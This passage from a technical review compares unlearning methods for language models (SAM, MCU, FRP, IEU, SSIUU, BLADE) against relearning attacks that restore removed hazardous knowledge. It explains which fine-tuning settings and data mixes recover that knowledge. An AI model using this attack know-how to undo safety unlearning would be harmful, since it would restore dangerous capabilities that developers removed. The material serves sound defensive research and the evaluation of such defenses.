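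*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* tested SAM against long attacks on Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers used Deeb and Roger's design but retrained for 100 epochs on WMDP and 30 on historical dates. They averaged accuracy over several epochs at a time and reported the highest average.

SAM gave GA, NPO and RMU little protection against a long relearning attack. Across three sets of facts (biology, cybersecurity and dates), adding SAM changed accuracy after relearning by less than two points in seven of the nine comparisons. It helped more with GA and NPO on biology, but accuracy still reached 62.4% and 61.9%, close to the original 64.0%. Its effect on MMLU ranged from a loss of 7.6 points to a gain of 6.4.

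### Changing the minor components

The same paper proposes minor component unlearning (MCU), which avoids the dominant directions in activation space, where retraining reverses changes fastest. The researchers think these directions represent features that many texts share, such as topic or sentence structure. During retraining, texts that share a feature push the activations the same way along that feature's direction. Minor directions represent details of individual texts, so pushes along them tend to cancel out.

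For a batch of $B$ texts, the researchers estimate the ratio of signal to noise in the retraining gradient along a direction as

$$\sqrt{\frac{B\rho}{1-\rho}}$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the variation along that direction that texts on the same topic have in common. With 16 texts in a batch, the ratio is 12 if $\rho$ is 0.9 and about 0.4 if $\rho$ is 0.01.

MCU subtracts the dominant directions from the activations before it computes the unlearning loss. Let $v_0$ be the direction of the average activation and $v_1,\dots,v_{K-1}$ the directions of greatest variation around that average. MCU replaces each activation $h$ with

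$$P(h)=h-\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}(h\cdot v_k)\,v_k$$

With RMU, for example, the loss on the forget set becomes $\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\lVert P(h_\theta(x))-c\,u\rVert^2$, so the model has to change along the remaining directions.

The researchers also applied MCU to MLP breaking, which makes the outputs of a model's feed-forward blocks perpendicular to their original values. In some runs, they added CIR, a method by Sondej and Yang that removes the most widely shared directions from each weight update. The table shows accuracy after the long relearning attacks.

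| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| RMU | 54.6% | 49.8% | 64.3% |
| RMU + MCU | 53.9% | 48.7% | 54.9% |
| RMU + CIR | 50.5% | 47.6% | 37.4% |
| RMU + CIR + SAM | 49.2% | 33.0% | 36.6% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 43.3% | 39.5% | 33.7% |
| MLP breaking + CIR | 37.2% | 29.7% | 39.4% |
| MLP breaking + CIR + SAM | 28.5% | 31.4% | 36.9% |
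| MLP breaking + CIR + MCU | 31.6% | 26.4% | 30.9% |

Adding MCU to RMU helped little except on dates. It helped more consistently when combined with CIR, lowering accuracy after relearning by 3.3 to 8.5 points. SAM also worked better with CIR, and it beat MCU in two of the six comparisons. In one of those two, adding SAM to RMU and CIR on biology also lowered the MMLU score from 63.7% to 57.2%.

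MLP breaking with CIR and MCU gave the best overall result. After 100 epochs of relearning on WMDP and 30 on dates, accuracy was 1 to 7 points above the 25% expected from guessing. MMLU accuracy was at most 1.3 points below the original 65.1%.

The WMDP comparisons used only 203 questions on cybersecurity and 144 on biology, which left about 41 and 29 for testing. The researchers scored the probability a model assigned to the correct option. This is more sensitive than counting right answers, but it doesn't make up for the small sample, so differences of a few points between the best combinations mean little.

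Further checks support the idea behind MCU. Among models with nearly equal accuracy before relearning, adding MCU to MLP breaking and CIR lowered accuracy after relearning from 38.9% to 32.6% on cybersecurity and from 29.6% to 25.4% on biology. Subtracting the same number of random directions instead gave 37.6% on cybersecurity, about the same as subtracting none.

They also designed an attack that trained the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's activations on 80% of the facts. Cybersecurity accuracy recovered to 58.6% in the model unlearned with GA, but to only 28.7% in the one unlearned with the MCU combination. This is a demanding test, though an attacker who already had the original model would have no reason to run it.

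These results are consistent with removal, but they don't prove it. The theory predicts that changes along minor directions recover slowly, and its argument that they may never recover applies only to fine-tuning on related text. There is also no version of Llama-3.1-8B trained without these facts to compare with.

### Choosing which weights to change

Siddiqui and colleagues found that image classifiers were more resistant to relearning the further their weights had moved. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues argued that distance is a poor predictor of resistance in language models because it doesn't account for which weights moved. They proposed a measure called the forget-retain alignment gap (FRAG).

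FRAG compares how much unlearning changed each weight with how much that weight matters for the two kinds of text. Let $x_j^f$ and $x_j^r$ be the typical sizes of input $j$ to a layer on forget-set and retain-set text. Apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero, the importance of weight $W_{ij}$ to each set is

$$F_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\frac{x_j^f}{x_j^r},\qquad R_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\frac{x_j^r}{x_j^f}$$

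If $D_{ij}$ is the squared change in the weight, then

$$\mathrm{FRAG}=\cos(F,D)-\cos(R,D)$$

Suppose a layer has two weights of size 1. The input to the first is three times as large on forget-set text as on retain-set text, and the input to the second is three times as large on retain-set text as on forget-set text. Changing only the first weight gives a FRAG of about 0.88, while changing both by the same amount gives a FRAG of zero, however large the change.

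Chen and colleagues added random noise to the weights of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as a control. The noise moved the weights a distance of 404, close to the 443 for their own unlearning method, but accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell only from 58.3% to 56.2%. Distance alone would have made this model look robust, although the noise had removed almost none of the tested knowledge.

They also compared 30 unlearned models that had different relearning results on TOFU. The amount recovered had a rank correlation of −0.36 with distance and −0.78 with FRAG. Without the models made with their own method, the correlations were −0.10 and −0.74. FRAG is therefore the better predictor here, but it mostly separates methods that change selected weights from methods that change nearly all of them. Ordinary methods such as NPO and RMU all score close to zero on FRAG, so it is little help in choosing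 between them.

Their unlearning method, forget-retain pruning (FRP), sets a small share of the feed-forward weights to zero, usually 3%. It picks large weights that matter for the forget set but not the retain set. On the same cybersecurity questions, FRP lowered accuracy to 42.9%, and one epoch of fine-tuning on the retain set left it at 41.7%. RMU lowered accuracy to 47.9%, and the same fine-tuning raised it to 55.2%. But FRP did much more damage to the model's general knowledge, lowering its MMLU score from 78.8% to 66.8%, compared with 78.2% for RMU.

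Fine-tuning on the retain set is also an easy test for FRP. Retain-set text hardly activates the inputs to the pruned weights, so training on it can do little to restore those weights. Forget-set text does activate those inputs, so the protection is weaker if the attacker has some.

### Partly random starting points

Training a fresh model to imitate the unlearned one leaves hidden knowledge behind in the old weights, but it costs about as much as pretraining. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee and colleagues therefore also tried a partial reset. They mixed the unlearned weights $\theta_u$ with random weights $\xi$,

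$$\theta_{\text{start}}=(1-m)\,\theta_u+m\,\xi$$

and trained the result to match the unlearned model's outputs. A larger $m$ destroys more of the hidden knowledge but makes the model take longer to repair. At the strongest setting, on small language and arithmetic tasks, the reset model resisted relearning about as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data. It needed 60% to 80% as much computation as that retraining, so the method offers durable removal at a cost that few developers could pay for every deletion request.

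Tran and Woo add the noise gradually. Their Influence Eliminating Unlearning, or IEU, updates the weights by the rule

$$\theta_t=\alpha\theta_{t-1}+(1-\alpha)\xi_t-\eta\nabla L(D_r)+c\,\eta\nabla L(D_f)$$

where $\xi_t$ is a new set of random weights at every step, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $c$ controls the strength of gradient ascent. Leaving aside the gradient terms, the share of the original weights that remains after $n$ steps is $\alpha^n$. With $\alpha=0.99$, that is 37% after 100 steps. Training on the retain set meanwhile repairs the abilities that the model should keep.

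One experiment used IEU to remove the influence of 30% of the training images from a classifier for TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs. With noise but no gradient ascent, the classifier recognized 88.1% of the retained images and 50.8% of the removed ones. A classifier retrained without the removed images recognized 93.0% of the retained images and 47.0% of the removed ones. Accuracy on new images was almost the same, at 54.0% with IEU and 54.6% with retraining. IEU therefore came fairly close to exact unlearning, though its accuracy on the retained images was about five percentage points lower.

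IEU's variants also scored consistently high on relearning convergence delay over 100 epochs, but Tran and Woo designed the method partly to make the loss harder to minimize, so some of the delay may not come from removing knowledge. IEU did not slow relearning on Stable Diffusion, though adding noise to a standard method still nearly halved how often the model produced explicit images. Tran and Woo have not tested IEU on language models.

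### Hiding an answer or erasing it

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for hidden knowledge in the activity of individual neurons. They multiplied each neuron's activation by the gradient of the answer's probability with respect to that activation:

$$A_i=h_i\,\frac{\partial P(y\mid x)}{\partial h_i}$$

The value is positive if the neuron makes the answer $y$ more likely, and negative if it makes $y$ less likely.

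If one neuron contributes +5 to an answer, unlearning could reduce that contribution to zero or train another neuron to contribute −5. Either change would stop the model from giving the answer, but to reverse the second, an attacker only has to weaken the suppressing neuron. Yang and colleagues found that most standard methods increased negative contributions much more than they reduced positive ones.

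Their method, SSIUU, adds to gradient difference a penalty for changing the negative contributions. They tested it on facts about celebrities that Llama-3.2 (3B) had learned in pretraining. The model originally answered 91.9% of the forget-set questions correctly, and every unlearning method lowered this to zero. The researchers then fine-tuned the unlearned models either on 10% or 30% of the forget set, testing them on the rest, or on 1,000 general instructions with answers. The table shows accuracy on the forgotten facts after each attack.

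| Method | Retain set, before attack | After 10% of forget set | After 30% of forget set | After general instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 81.0% | 48.1% | 54.8% | 33.3% |
| RMU | 77.8% | 52.6% | 75.5% | 14.3% |
| NPO | 77.6% | 18.3% | 18.8% | 18.6% |
| SSIUU | 84.7% | 14.8% | 14.3% | 13.3% |

SSIUU had the lowest score after every attack and preserved more of the retain set than the other methods, though its retain-set score fell below the original 89.2%. NPO was a close second on forgetting. On Qwen-2.5 (3B), fine-tuning on 30% of the forget set raised SSIUU's accuracy to 29.4%, restoring a good deal of the knowledge it had removed.

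SSIUU's low scores probably don't mean the facts are gone. Yang and colleagues put random guessing on these questions at 33%, so a model that had lost the facts should score about that. A score of zero before the attack suggests that unlearning trained the model to avoid the correct answers, and a score of 14% afterward suggests that it still does. Even so, SSIUU may suppress answers less than gradient difference does.

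### Good scores that don't last

Toufikuzzaman and colleagues designed BLADE to remove knowledge without damaging the rest of the model. It repeatedly repairs performance on the retain set, then takes a small forgetting step. For each of the $N$ tokens in a forget-set answer, it raises the entropy $H(p_t)$ of the model's next-token probabilities, a measure of uncertainty, until it reaches a target:

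$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\max\bigl(0,\ \tau\log V-H(p_t)\bigr)$$

$V$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and $\tau$ is 0.7. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, BLADE stops once the model's uncertainty equals that of an even choice among about 3,800 tokens. If retain-set loss exceeds a limit, BLADE also gives more weight to protecting that set, and lowers the weight only slowly afterward.

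Toufikuzzaman and colleagues compared BLADE with PDU, an earlier method that also adjusts this balance during training. They tested both on TOFU with two model sizes and three forget sets, and combined retained ability and forgetting into a score from 0 to 1. BLADE scored 0.80 to 0.85, and PDU scored 0.69 to 0.86. An automated search for hostile prompts that would bring back the forgotten answers succeeded against BLADE in at most 8% of cases.

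They then fine-tuned the unlearned models on the forget set for one epoch. The combined score fell by an average of 69% for BLADE, to about 0.25, and 61% for PDU, to about 0.30. They ran each test only once. The score is a harmonic mean, so it drops sharply if any one component does. The forget set also contained the answers, so the fine-tuning could have taught them anew instead of restoring removed knowledge. But in experiments by Chen and colleagues, models never trained on the material gained little from one epoch of similar fine-tuning, so new teaching probably explains only a small part of the drop.

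Toufikuzzaman and colleagues suggest that BLADE removes only just enough to hide the knowledge at the level of individual tokens. The entropy target would have that effect, because a token stops contributing to the forgetting loss as soon as it reaches the target. BLADE also trains only LoRA corrections and leaves the original weights intact.

Even before relearning, BLADE's scores were suspiciously high. A never-trained model scored only 0.66 to 0.70, well below BLADE, because its fluent guesses share some words with the correct answers. When asked about Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's gender, BLADE's model wrote fragments of words. The combined score counts this as better forgetting, although a model that had never learned about him would have answered in normal sentences.

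### Ten epochs of relearning

A defense can look stronger than it is when the attack lasts only one epoch. Chen and colleagues tested longer attacks on versions of Llama-3.2-1B that had unlearned a tenth of TOFU, fine-tuning them on the forget and retain sets together for up to ten epochs. The table shows the models' extraction strength, which is near 1 when a model can complete a forgotten answer given very little of its beginning.

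| Epochs | Never-trained | RMU | NPO | FRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.062 |
| 1 | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 |
| 2 | 0.084 | 0.649 | 0.200 | 0.161 |
| 3 | 0.097 | 0.792 | 0.255 | 0.203 |
| 5 | 0.126 | 0.936 | 0.404 | 0.318 |
| 10 | 0.365 | 0.999 | 0.820 | 0.752 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the knowledge eventually returns with every method, so what matters is how fast. The never-trained model's score also rose, by 44% as much as FRP's, because the attack data contained the answers. A substantial part of the later recovery could therefore be new learning. The experiment also covers only three unlearning methods on one small model, so it doesn't show that every possible defense would fail.

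Learning times give a better idea of how much knowledge survived. The never-trained model took ten epochs to reach 0.365. RMU's model passed that score within one epoch, NPO's took about four and a half, and FRP's took between five and six, judging from the points on either side. RMU's model therefore needed over 90% fewer epochs than the never-trained model, NPO's about 55% fewer, and FRP's about 40% to 50% fewer. All three probably kept some of the knowledge, though FRP's model may have kept less or may just have become slower to train.

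FRP's advantage over NPO is small after accounting for the damage to the models. Before the attack, FRP's model scored 0.405 for utility and NPO's scored 0.568. In the first epoch, FRP's extraction strength rose slightly more than NPO's, by 0.058 versus 0.052. In a separate comparison at roughly equal utility, FRP recovered 1.9 to 4.9 times less than RMU after one epoch, but Chen and colleagues ran no such comparison with NPO.

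Slowing an attacker down does little to protect small models. A short attack took Chen and colleagues about 30 minutes on a model with 1 billion weights and over an hour on one with 14 billion. If a defense made the attack on the larger model ten times slower, anyone who could run a computer overnight could still carry it out. Slower relearning is more useful to a company that hosts the model and can limit how much fine-tuning its customers do.

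### Why the attack needs tuning

An attack can fail because the knowledge is gone or because the tester chose poor training settings, which can make a model look resistant even if it isn't. If the steps are too small, the model barely changes. If they are too large, fine-tuning destroys the model's general abilities, so the model can't answer the questions even if the knowledge is still there.

Chen and colleagues measured how much this matters by varying one part of the attack at a time. Changing only the learning rate moved the RMU model's extraction strength after one epoch from 0.047 to 0.611. Three of the five optimizer settings they tried were not effective attacks on any of the models. The choice of data mattered too. Fine-tuning on the forget set or the retain set alone restored almost nothing to the RMU model, while fine-tuning on both raised its extraction strength to 0.461. A tester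 who tried only one of the weak attacks would have concluded that RMU was robust.

An attacker who has downloaded a model can start again from a fresh copy after each failed attempt and keep the best result. A tester should likewise try many settings on each defended model separately to find the strongest attack, since settings that work against one defense may fail against another. The tester should search just as thoroughly on the never-trained model, partly because the best of many runs will include some luck.

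A developer who tests a model for hazardous knowledge has reason not to publish the settings that broke its defense, but can still report how many attempts the testers made, how long the attacks ran, the highest score they recovered and how useful the model was before and after. Those figures let others judge the defense without showing them how to defeat it.
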